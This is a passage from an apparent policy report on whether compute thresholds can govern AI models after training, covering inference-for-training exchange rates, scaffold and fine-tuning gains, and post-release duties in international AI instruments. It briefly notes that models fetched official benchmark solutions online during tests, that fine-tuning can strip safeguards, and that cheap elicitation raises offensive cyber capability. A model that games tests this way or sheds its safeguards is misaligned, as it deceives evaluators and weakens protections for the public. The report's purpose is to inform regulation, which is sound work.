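Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of 25. But 1.6 million divided by 111,300 is 14.4, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. Rounding cannot explain the gap, because any number that rounds to 1.6 million gives a factor between 13.9 and 14.9. Nor can different data, because the appendix derives the 1.4 from the same points on the same curves as the token counts. The most likely cause is that "14 times" was miswritten as "1.4 orders of magnitude", though nothing in the post confirms this. Drafters should use the factor of 14, which they can recalculate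 from the token counts. It is also the more worrying figure, because it means less inference compute is needed to replace the same amount of training compute.

This possible mistake is easy to miss because 1.4 agrees closely with other estimates. Ord's rule of thumb implies 1.43. Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, who analysed the trade-off for Epoch AI in 2023, expected each technique to save about one order of magnitude of training compute for somewhat more than one of inference compute. Ruiloba Portilla summarises their range as one to two. These estimates are not independent, because Ord's rule draws on Villalobos and Atkinson's work.

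| Estimate | Extra inference that makes up for a tenfold cut in training |
|---|---|
| Ruiloba Portilla, from the token counts | 14 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, as stated | 25 times |
| Ord's rule of thumb | 27 times |
| Villalobos and Atkinson | 10 to 100 times |

Generating 14 times as many tokens costs very little. At the $2.50 per million output tokens that Cursor charges for Composer 2.5, the larger model's 111,300 tokens would cost 28 cents and the smaller model's 1.6 million would cost $4. A model the size of Kimi K2 would use about 10¹⁷ FLOP to generate 1.6 million tokens. That is under two minutes of work for one H100 at full speed, too little to notice on a large cluster.

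The difference in compute is smaller still, because the larger model uses more compute per token. Ord calculates that when developers raise training compute tenfold in the usual way, splitting the increase evenly between parameters and data, each token takes about three times as much compute to produce. On that basis, the smaller model needs only about 4.5 times as much compute as the larger one to reach the same score. The larger gpt-oss model uses only about 1.4 times as much compute per token as the smaller one, so running the smaller one would save a user less per token.

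These sums are for one run through one exam. A company that answers millions of questions a day would pay the extra on every question, and would probably do better to train a larger model. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* shows that if a tenfold rise in one kind of compute can replace a tenfold rise in the other, spending equally on both is cheapest. People with a few very valuable tasks, such as a group seeking help with a biological weapon, therefore have the most reason to use extreme amounts of inference. Ord points out that someone who wants one answer could have a model write trillions of tokens, as many as it was trained on, before the cost approached that of training.

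### Why a small model may never match a much larger one

If the exchange rate held over three orders of magnitude, a model trained on 10²⁴ FLOP could match one trained on 10²⁷ by using about 3,000 times as much inference, based on the token counts, or about 16,000 times as much, based on the stated rate of 1.4. At the same price per token, even 16,000 times as much inference would cost only about $4,500 for the exam above. Cost would therefore not be an obstacle, and a training threshold would hold only if the extra tokens stopped helping.

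Several findings suggest that the gains from extra inference compute eventually stop. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* describes the trade-off between training and inference compute as working only within a limited span, often a few orders of magnitude. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that span for each technique. The table gives their figures, converted from orders of magnitude, for the three techniques that use more inference compute on a finished model.

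| Technique | Most training compute it can replace | Extra inference this takes |
|---|---|---|
| Many attempts, when checking an answer is cheap | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
| Many attempts, when checking an answer is expensive | 10 times | 28 times |
| Tree search, as in AlphaGo Zero | 40 times | 40 times |

When outputs are hard to check, as with essays, business plans and most laboratory work, this method could raise a model trained on 10²⁴ FLOP to the level of one trained on 10²⁵, but no further. Combining techniques raises it more. Villalobos and Atkinson expected combinations to save two or three orders of magnitude of training compute, with little benefit from using more than two techniques, so 10²⁷ would be the upper end of what this model could match.

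Extra inference can add much more when answers are easy to check, as with programs that can be tested or formal proofs that a proof-checker can verify. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that for such tasks, a million times more inference could close the whole gap between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷. They expected few economically important tasks to qualify, but breaking into computers is plausibly one. An attacker can usually tell whether an attempt has worked, and can keep trying if failed attempts take few resources and go unnoticed.

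### Many attempts and many agents

Ruiloba Portilla's test runs record how well a model does when it writes more tokens in one run through a benchmark, but they don't cover a user who collects thousands of separate attempts and filters them. Brown (2025) studied repeated sampling directly in an Oxford thesis, *Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute*. The share of problems that at least one attempt solved often rose by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in attempts, across four orders of magnitude. These gains continued for much longer than the flattening curves on exam scores would suggest, but they lead to better results only if the user can pick out the correct attempt.

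The public data are also very thin once divided by training compute, token budget and release date. Ruiloba Portilla could not tell whether returns are diminishing more slowly than before within a band of training compute, or whether the exchange rate is shifting. Errors in the training compute estimates are large enough to change the estimated exchange rate. The benchmarks lean towards science, mathematics and other subjects with checkable answers, so they include little on persuasion, planning or running an organisation.

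Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that models have used more tokens partly because people give them longer tasks, just as a month of a person's work costs more than a day's. It defines inference scaling as spending more relative to what a person would cost for the same task. Redwood Research expects gains to be proportional to spending at first, then to level off. In fields where answers are easy to check, there may be a long stretch in between where, for example, eight times the inference lets a model do tasks twice as long. It illustrates these expectations with invented data. A rule that counted tokens per task would catch long, ordinary tasks along with the unusual effort it was meant for.

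The largest run to date for which the developer has published token counts is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In September 2026, an internal OpenAI model proved that solutions to these equations can break down in finite time, settling one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that roughly 10,000 agents worked on the effort and that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars". According to OpenAI's account, quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), the agents took about 88 hours. They sent each other 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem, out of 300 billion on all the problems they tried. At public prices for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest released model at the time, 130 billion tokens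 would cost $6.5 million.

The 130 billion tokens are more than a million times the 111,300 in the exam example, and about as far as Villalobos and Atkinson thought inference could usefully be scaled. Even so, if the model had been the size of Kimi K2, writing them would have taken about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below the MIRI draft's reporting threshold for training. OpenAI's model is probably larger, and this estimate leaves out the compute used to read all those messages, so the true figure could be many times higher.

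It is unclear from the run how much the inference contributed. OpenAI described the model as "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra, and has not published a comparison with a single agent or a smaller model on the same problem. OpenAI also could not rule out that its models had improved by learning from two mathematicians who had used its products on closely related problems. Proofs are also the most favourable case for heavy inference, because a computer can check them. GPT-6 Astra checked this one in 17 hours.

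Smaller budgets can also produce substantial results. OpenAI reportedly spent under $2,000 on each of the ten problems in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, whose main results had seen no progress for at least a decade (Willison, 2026). Willison adds that OpenAI did not disclose how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success, a number needed to work out the real cost of a solution.

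### Setting a margin below a training threshold

Davidson and colleagues recommend a "safety buffer", meaning that protective measures should start below the level of capability considered dangerous. To apply this to a threshold in FLOP, a drafter estimates the training compute at which a model becomes dangerous in ordinary use, then divides it by the largest compute-equivalent gain that users are likely to get before the threshold is next revised.

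Suppose models become dangerous at 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. If answers are hard to check, one inference technique can replace a factor of ten in training compute, so the threshold should be no higher than 10²⁵. Allowing for combinations of techniques would lower it to 10²⁴. Scaffolds and fine-tuning add further gains, but some of these overlap with the gains from inference, so drafters should not simply multiply them all together. Drafters should therefore allow at least one order of magnitude for inference, which, on the estimates above, an ordinary user could gain for a few dollars.

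For tasks whose answers are easy to check, the same method gives a threshold of 10²³ FLOP. By Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of rental prices, a run of that size would cost about $70,000. The threshold would therefore cover universities and small firms, and the regulator would lose the main advantage of having a threshold. It is better to set the margin for the general case and to deal with hacking and similar tasks through duties on use, for example on providers that sell very large amounts of inference to one customer.

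Ord also suggests keeping a high threshold for all models and adding a lower one, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, for models whose post-training prepares them for heavy inference. He acknowledges that this would be more complicated and make the cutoff less clear. Since developers now routinely train their models to reason at length, the lower threshold would in practice apply to most of the serious models, and a drafter might as well apply it to all models.

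The estimate behind the drafter's number should come from tests with a token budget large enough that more tokens no longer raise the score, because default settings will make the gain look too small. The definition of training compute should also include inference that a developer uses to produce training data. Otherwise, the loop in Ord's second argument could run below the threshold indefinitely. The agreement also needs a schedule for revision. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores for the same number of tokens rose from one half-year to the next, so a margin that is adequate at signing could be too small within a year or two.

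## Estimating what scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning add

Users can also improve a finished model by giving it tools or a better scaffold, or by fine-tuning it. In recent tests on software tasks, replacing one good scaffold with another usually changed a model's score by less than five points. The gains are larger when a model had no tools before, when its operator can easily retry a task, or when someone fine-tunes it for a narrow job. Most of these improvements take little or no training compute.

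### How to measure a gain

To measure what a scaffold adds, a tester runs the same model on the same tasks with the old scaffold and the new one, and gives both runs the same budget. The difference in score is the estimated gain. The same method works for a tool or a round of fine-tuning, provided the tester changes nothing else.

The tester also needs to repeat a run with nothing changed, because an agent rarely solves the same tasks twice. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, say that most comparisons leave out this control ("harness" is another word for scaffold). They cite a study in which ten identical runs on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points. The benchmark has 500 real problems from public software projects, and an agent solves one if its repair passes the project's tests. In one of Liu and Han's own comparisons, three scaffolds finished within 0.2 points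 of each other. In a repeat of that comparison, one scaffold trailed another by 3.4 points, a statistically significant gap. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

Token budgets matter because one scaffold can outperform another by using more tokens. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. With MiniMax M2.5, the OpenCode scaffold solved 46% of the tasks and the Goose scaffold solved 38%, but OpenCode used about 42 times as many tokens per solved task. Goose could have attempted every task dozens of times with those tokens, so the eight-point lead is poor evidence that OpenCode brings out more of the model's ability. Part of the difference in tokens may come from how each scaffold counts them.

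Unequal effort by testers can distort a result even more. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested the OpenClaw scaffold with the model GLM 5.1 on 350 software repairs. The agent solved 19.3% of them with a minimal connection between the scaffold and the benchmark, and 71.2% with a full connection, which collects the agent's changes directly from the project's files. With the minimal connection, the scoring software could not apply 69% of the repairs. A tester who connected a favoured scaffold carefully and OpenClaw minimally could have reported a gain of about fifty percentage points, although the seven fully connected scaffolds were only ten points apart on this model.

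Internet access can also spoil a comparison. Liu and Han initially let their agents go online, but the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the official repair in 71% of their attempts, so Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off internet access.

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, has a checklist for studying it called *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Researchers who follow it set an appropriate baseline, run a pilot study, keep test data out of the tuning, and report negative as well as positive results.

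Developers differ widely in how much elicitation they report. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, compared published information on eight developers' models. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported methods such as tools, scaffolds and repeated attempts, but it found no mention of such methods for models from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. An agreement that relied on developers' own scores could underrate the models whose developers put the least effort into elicitation.

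### The first systematic estimate

Davidson and colleagues made the first systematic estimate in December 2023. They sorted the techniques into five types and converted the improvements into compute-equivalent gains where the data allowed. The numbers are out of date, because they describe models such as GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, but they show that large gains could be cheap.

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning compute as a share of original training | Inference per task |
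|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, a model that learned to use a calculator, search engine and calendar | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; none in translation | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language benchmark, about 2 on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches through possible solutions | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | None | About 80 times |
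| Choosing between solutions | AlphaCode's selection from thousands of candidate programs | About 6 on a programming benchmark | About 0.45% | Less than 2 times |
| Better data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | About 10% | Unchanged |

Toolformer shows how the team arrived at these numbers. Its developers fine-tuned a model of about 6 billion parameters on about 260 million tokens, which takes about 10¹⁹ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. Training the original model took 1.5 × 10²² FLOP. The fine-tuned model beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks, and GPT-3 used about 20 times as much training compute as the original model, so the gain on those benchmarks was equivalent to increasing training compute at least 20-fold.

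Such gains can be very narrow. The largest, above 3,900, came from training a model to follow instructions, but that training brought no gain on many other language benchmarks. The method also fails when the bare model cannot attempt the task at all. One scaffold let GPT-4 plan chemistry experiments and carry them out through a laboratory robot. A text model without access to a robot could not carry them out, however much compute was used to train it. Davidson and colleagues therefore gave no figure for many of the scaffolds they reviewed. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, a later attempt to project the trend, concluded that the data were insufficient and called for experiments that test how enhancements combine and measure dangerous capabilities directly.

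### The same model in different scaffolds

In the most careful recent comparison in software engineering, Liu and Han tested seven models with three scaffolds: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. Four of the models attempted 445 scorable tasks, giving twelve pairwise comparisons of scaffolds on the same model. In eight of these, the data ruled out a difference of more than 5 points. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold. Switching models changed the outcome of 26%.

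There were exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two, apparently because it does not continue a response that has hit the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks. The most expensive scaffold cost less than 10% more than the cheapest with some models, but up to four times as much with another.

Every run in this study used a working scaffold, because a model with no tools could not open the files it was supposed to repair. The results therefore show only how much the choice between good scaffolds matters. Kimi K2.5's twenty-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam, from search, a browser and a way to run code, comes closer to showing how much having a scaffold adds.

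For longer tasks, the best evidence comes from METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR normally uses its own general-purpose scaffolds, and critics suspected that companies' specialised products would do better. METR therefore tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex, with the same token budgets as in its own scaffolds. When METR resampled the results, Claude Code beat METR's scaffolds in 50.7% of the samples and Codex did so in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

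To put equal effort into each scaffold, METR's researcher also read the runs in which the commercial scaffolds did much worse, and corrected the score where the grading code had rejected right answers over stray spaces or line breaks. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed the result. The comparison is still uncertain because METR's adaptations of the two products were rough and both products are designed for a person who checks in on the work.

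The evidence from cyber security is less reassuring. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured how far an adversary could improve an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, with eight hours on one H100, at a cost of less than $36. The test was 36 puzzles from a security contest for high-school students. The unimproved agent solved 58% in a single attempt, and the best use of the budget raised this to above 81%. The options included more attempts, longer sessions, revised instructions, a reworked scaffold and fine-tuning. At this budget, most of the risk came from extra inference compute, and only where the agent could start afresh after a failure.

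The five methods shared a budget, but the baseline was a single attempt that used much less. The puzzles were few and easy, and the model is now old. Still, eight hours on an H100 is at most 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which would be several hundred times below the reporting threshold in the MIRI draft even if all of it had been training. AISI also found that results depended on budget in its own cyber tests, where models solved about 8% of the tasks only after testers raised the allowance from 10 to 50 million tokens. It could not measure precisely how much of the performance came from the scaffold rather than the model.

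### What fine-tuning adds

Fine-tuning can bring large gains in a narrow field with a tiny share of the original training compute. One of Davidson and colleagues' examples is WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that answers questions using a web browser. OpenAI fine-tuned it on 6,209 human demonstrations, or 10 to 25 million tokens counting repeats. The original training used 300 billion tokens, so the fine-tuning took about 0.01% as much compute. Increasing the number of demonstrations eightfold improved the answers more than making the model thirteen times larger.

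Wei and colleagues used even less data. They trained the model for five passes on 33 of their agent's successful attempts at practice puzzles. The new version beat the original on unseen puzzles from the same contest. Even at 30,000 tokens per attempt, the fine-tuning would have taken about 10¹⁸ FLOP. Training for ten passes made the agent's attempts less varied, which lowered its score when it could try many times.

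These gains may not carry over to other work. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) tested models fine-tuned on output from SWE-agent, a programming scaffold. Each model beat the one it was fine-tuned from when run inside a scaffold, but the larger model, with 32 billion parameters, did not do so without one. Liu and Han cite another study in which models fine-tuned on one scaffold's output lost as much as 29 points when moved to another. A drafter who tests a modified model outside its intended setting could therefore miss most of the gain.

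Broader post-training can improve a model more evenly. According to Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, the developers of the open model OLMoE raised its average on a set of evaluations from 35 to 48 while leaving most of the pre-training unchanged. Fine-tuning can also use a lot of compute. For example, Cursor's fine-tuning accounted for 85% of the total compute for Composer 2.5. A company is likely to need a large cluster only for broad gains, not for narrow ones.

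Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards built into a model, as Ansari notes.

### Do newer models still need scaffolds?

Scaffolds once had to supply planning, error-checking and a way to use tools. Developers now train models to do much of this without a scaffold. Cursor, for instance, trains its models inside replicas of its own product. If this continues, the gain from adding a scaffold should shrink with each generation of models.

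Some evidence supports this. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored from 23.2% to 38.8% in software engineering depending on its scaffold. For newer Claude and Gemini models, the gap between a public scaffold and the developer's own was only 2 to 4 points. When Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, removing the file-editing tools, removing the command line, or using a year-old release of Claude Code changed the result on the 45 hardest tasks by at most one task.

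Weaker models also seem to depend more on their scaffolds. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, GLM 5.1 scored 62.9% in a scaffold called GenericAgent and 73.1% in Hermes Agent. The less capable Qwen 3.6-flash scored 38.5% in GenericAgent and 62.8% in Hermes Agent, a gap more than twice as wide.

However, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. METR found no such advantage for Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, but it used different tasks and compared Claude Code with a different scaffold. The paper also reports that, on one public leaderboard, the same model's score can differ by up to nearly 48 points between scaffolds. Differences that large are suspect because a faulty connection can produce them, as in the OpenClaw case.

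The gap may also be shrinking partly for reasons other than scaffolds mattering less. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares the best model in a minimal scaffold with the best complete agent on SWE-bench. In late 2024 the complete agent's success rate was almost 40% higher. The gap has since narrowed, but AISI cannot tell whether scaffolds matter less, the benchmark has become too easy, or scaffold builders haven't caught up with the latest models. Liu and Han's results make the second explanation plausible. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93% to 95% of their larger set in every scaffold, which left little room for a better scaffold to raise the score.

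To reconcile the evidence, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (*Position*, 2026), from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, propose that basic aids bring diminishing returns as models improve, while complex systems, such as groups of agents with many tools, can bring increasing returns because a capable model makes better use of them. One of their examples is Google's Big Sleep, which combined a model with a code browser and a debugger and found a previously unknown software vulnerability. The fixed-model comparisons above hardly test this idea, since they mostly cover ordinary programming agents. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run used a far larger system, but there is no published fixed-model comparison for it.

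### What a FLOP count would register

Thresholds are based on how much compute a modifier used for training, which is a poor guide to how much the model improved. The table compares some of the changes above with the MIRI draft's reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP.

| Change | Compute that counts as training | Result at a threshold of 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor's further training of K2.5 for Composer 2.5 | About 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Far above it |
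| Fine-tuning Toolformer | About 10¹⁹ FLOP | A thousand times below it |
| Fine-tuning on 33 successful attempts | About 10¹⁸ FLOP | Ten thousand times below it |
| Replacing a scaffold | None | Nothing to count |
| Adding search, a browser and a way to run code | None | Nothing to count |

Drafters could not solve this problem by lowering the threshold. A single H100 at full speed performs 10¹⁹ FLOP in under three hours, so a threshold that low would cover anyone who rented one chip for an afternoon and would still miss every scaffold. Adding successive runs together would cover a company that trains the same model every day, but not someone who needs only one small fine-tune. For small changes, a duty has to depend on something other than compute, such as a measured rise in a dangerous capability or someone's purpose in running the model.

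Goemans and colleagues point to another gain that operation counts don't capture. A government could combine a model with classified data or restricted equipment that the developer never had. Outside testers could not measure the result because they would lack the same data or equipment.

These numbers also affect the margin below a training threshold. Nobody has converted the recent scaffold results into compute-equivalent gains, and the 2023 figures are too old to use. A drafter can avoid part of the problem by basing the threshold on tests of models in a competent scaffold with a generous budget. The software evidence suggests that switching to another good scaffold would then add only a few points in most cases, though a weak model needs a larger margin than a strong one. If the tests used bare models, the margin would also have to cover the whole gain from tools, which is much larger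 and harder to estimate.

Such tests go out of date. Goemans and colleagues note that once people know how to build a scaffold, it spreads freely, so one publication can improve every copy of a model already in use. Any test result that an agreement relies on should therefore include the scaffold, the token budget and the date.

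## Finding the duties that existing international instruments already impose

States have already agreed on several texts that cover AI systems after release, and drafters can build on them. Of the six main ones, only the Council of Europe's convention is a treaty, and it has not entered into force. The others, which are recommendations, a code of conduct and a guide for companies, are not legally binding. None of the six requires anyone to limit the computation used to run a model or lets one state inspect what another state's companies run.

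### What the treaty covers

The Council of Europe (2024) opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. Eleven states that are not members of the Council, including the United States, Canada and Japan, joined the negotiations.

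Article 3 applies the Convention to "activities within the lifecycle of artificial intelligence systems" that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The treaty does not list these activities, but the Council of Europe's (2024) explanatory report gives eight examples, including "fine-tuning existing models for specific tasks", deployment, and operation and monitoring. The drafters meant to include every activity from design to retirement, "no matter which actor is involved", and noted that the cycle may start again after a substantial change to the system or its intended use. On that reading, Moonshot, Cursor, Fireworks and a firm that gives Cursor to its engineers all take part in the lifecycle. However, the Council does not treat the report as an authoritative interpretation of the treaty.

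The treaty is much less strict about companies than about governments. A party must apply it to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private actors, the party must "address risks and impacts", but it may either apply the Convention's main obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures". It announces its choice in a declaration, which it can change at any time. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, those other measures may be voluntary. A party could therefore ask companies to follow a code of conduct, and a modifier such as Cursor would acquire no legal duty. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, attributes the treaty's handling of public and private actors to the setting in which states negotiated it.

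Three parties or signatories have deposited declarations so far. Norway will apply the main obligations to private actors. The EU will do so through its AI Act, for companies "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the Union. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures without specifying them.

National defence falls outside the Convention, which leaves military agents to other negotiations, such as the talks on autonomous weapons. Parties also need not apply the Convention to activities that protect their national security interests, whoever carries them out. A private contractor running a model for an intelligence agency could therefore be exempt, while a bank using the same model would not be. Exempt activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, but each state decides which activities qualify, and the other parties have no way under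 the treaty to check.

The Convention does not apply to research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with rights. This exclusion makes it almost the reverse of the MIRI draft, which controls training and leaves most deployment alone. Once a system is released, its design and development should in principle comply too, according to the explanatory report. It is unclear whether a model that a laboratory gives only to its own staff counts as "available for use". If it does not, a company could automate much of its AI research with an unreleased model and remain outside the treaty.

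### What the treaty requires after release

Article 16 contains the duty most relevant to changes after training. It requires each party to adopt or maintain measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems. These measures must apply repeatedly throughout the lifecycle and include monitoring and documentation. Where appropriate, they must also require testing of systems before first use and "when they are significantly modified".

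This wording covers several activities that the MIRI draft allows. A small fine-tune is not exempt, because the Convention has no compute threshold. A new scaffold could also be covered, because the duty applies to the "system", which Article 2 defines as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. Giving Kimi K2.5 a browser and a way to run code changes the system even though the model's parameters stay the same. A newly released agent would need testing before its first use. A thousandfold rise in inference is harder to describe as a modification, so it would probably fall only under the general duty to monitor risks.

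All of this depends on two loose terms, "where appropriate" and "significantly", which the treaty does not define. The parties also have wide discretion over how to carry out the article. One state could treat each of the updates Cursor makes every five hours as routine maintenance, while another could add up a month of them and demand a new test, and both could plausibly claim to comply.

The activity must also threaten human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An agent that helps someone make a biological weapon arguably qualifies, since it endangers lives. But the explanatory report illustrates the risks with welfare benefits, credit decisions, recruitment, policing and border control, and a state could argue that the drafters had such uses in mind. Article 16 also obliges each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on certain uses, but each party decides for itself whether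 a use is bad enough to act on, and how.

Enforcement is mostly domestic. Every party must set up or designate an independent oversight body, which may sit inside a government department. Each party must also report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that. The Conference can make non-binding recommendations on how to interpret the treaty. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. The treaty provides for no inspectors or penalties, and a party can leave on about three months' notice.

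### Who has joined

In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* page listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, Israel and the EU. Only the EU had ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026. A signature alone does not oblige a state to carry out the duties described above.

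The Convention enters into force after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them member states of the Council of Europe. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, so four more ratifications are needed. If all four came in December 2026, the Convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

China is absent from the Convention and could not easily join. Only Council members, the EU and the outside states that took part in the negotiations can sign it. Any other state must wait until the treaty is in force and then be invited, with the consent of every party. This membership would be a poor starting point for an agreement that depends on both the United States and China.

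### The texts that do not bind

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence in 2019 and revised it in 2024. Its most influential part has been its definition of an AI system, which ends with the point that systems differ in their "autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment". The OECD reports that the EU's AI Act, the Council of Europe's convention, the main American risk framework and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations' guide all use this definition or a slightly modified version. Under the Recommendation, operators should also be able to override, repair or retire a system that threatens undue harm.

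UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. It includes maintenance, monitoring and end of use in the AI lifecycle, and recommends that governments introduce ethical impact assessments. UN General Assembly resolution 78/265, from March 2024, covers only non-military systems. It calls on states to stop using systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law, and encourages mechanisms for users and outsiders to report vulnerabilities and misuse after deployment.

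In October 2023, the G7 governments adopted the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Under the code, they should find and fix vulnerabilities after deployment and, where appropriate, deal with incidents and patterns of misuse. These provisions for companies are more specific than any in the UNESCO or UN texts, but they are voluntary.

| Text | Binding force | Actors covered | Stage covered | A concrete duty after release | Means of enforcement |
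|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Binding on parties, once in force | Public authorities; companies by a route each party chooses | Whole lifecycle, except most research before release | Test significantly modified systems, where appropriate | National oversight bodies; reports to the other parties |
| OECD AI Recommendation | None | Governments and organisations active in AI | Whole lifecycle | Be able to override, repair or retire a harmful system | No penalties |
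| UNESCO Recommendation | None | Mainly governments | Whole lifecycle | Assess and monitor ethical impact | No penalties |
| UN resolution 78/265 | None | Mainly governments | Whole lifecycle of non-military systems | Stop uses that cannot comply with human rights law | No penalties |
| G7 code of conduct | None | Developers of advanced AI | Development and the period after release | Find and fix vulnerabilities, and deal with misuse | Voluntary reports |
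| OECD guidance for companies | None | Suppliers, developers and business users | Whole supply chain | Check customers, monitor use, suspend a harmful system | Complaints to national contact points |

### The OECD's guidance for companies

The most detailed of the six is the OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, published on 19 February 2026, according to Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. Due diligence here means a company's process for finding, preventing and accounting for the harm connected with its business. It differs from state due diligence, a state's duty under international law to take reasonable steps against harm by private parties under its control.

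The guidance applies the OECD's general guidelines for multinational companies to AI. Those guidelines are voluntary for companies, but governments "have committed to actively promote and implement" them, according to ICSI, the Indian professional body for company secretaries. Participating governments also run national contact points, which hear complaints against companies and offer mediation but cannot impose penalties.

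The guidance covers firms that supply inputs, firms that take part in a system's lifecycle, and firms that use AI in their business. Moonshot and Cursor belong to the second group, and a software firm that buys Cursor belongs to the third. For deployment, the OECD suggests releasing a system gradually as evidence about its risks comes in, collecting information about customers, restricting some users or some capabilities, and watching for changes in behaviour. When severe harm is imminent or under way, a company should stop development and deployment until it can manage the risk. The OECD also wants a "high bar" for bringing back a model that has proved capable of causing harm.

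Two of the suggestions bear on gaps in the MIRI draft. One is a limit on how many outputs a user can generate in a given time, which is the closest any of the six texts comes to a control on inference. It is meant to hinder misuse, and a user could still use a lot of compute on a few long answers. The other is a reminder to consider misuse from internal use before deployment, a case the Convention leaves unclear. The advice on deployment includes fine-tuning as a way to correct a released system, but no warning that it can also make one more dangerous.

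The test of a company's involvement in harm is useful for dividing duties along a supply chain. A company may cause the harm, contribute to it substantially, or only be linked to it through a business partner, and its responsibility decreases in that order. The OECD gives the example of a company that sells software for monitoring workers. The company contributes to the harm if it supplies the software, without adequate safeguards, to an employer with a record of unlawful union-busting. It does not contribute if it sells the software for a study to a university with no such record, and the university then secretly monitors its own staff.

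A seller can keep some influence after the sale by withholding updates, support or access to its servers. This works on a customer who uses a model through the developer's service, but not on someone who has downloaded K2.5 and runs it on their own hardware. The OECD concedes that licence terms are also difficult to enforce for fully downloadable systems.

TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, objected to the guidance's "risk-agnostic approach" and had expected concrete actions on risks to workers. OECD Watch, a network of civil society organisations, was disappointed that the text does not identify AI's many human and environmental risks, though it credited the guidance with bringing AI under the OECD's risk-based approach. The complaint matters to a drafter because a company that decides for itself which risks are serious can give little weight to those that cost most to fix.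 The OECD also says its practical examples are not exhaustive and will not all suit every situation, so each company is left to choose among them.

### How much of this a binding agreement can use

The claim to cover the whole lifecycle is accurate about subject matter, since at least one of these texts covers each stage from design to retirement and each kind of company in the chain that produced Composer 2. The duties are much more limited. The Convention's requirement to test after significant modification is the only legally binding duty that applies when a released system changes. It is not yet in force, applies only "where appropriate", and covers most companies only if their government so chooses.

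Defenders of principle-based texts can fairly answer that precise rules go out of date. The Council of Europe's drafters deliberately wrote their principles "at a high level of generality" so that parties could apply them as circumstances changed. Later events support that choice. In 2024 Heim and Koessler had good grounds for advising regulators to count only pre-training compute, but one of those grounds no longer holds since Composer 2.5. A duty to test a significantly modified system covers Composer 2.5 without amendment.

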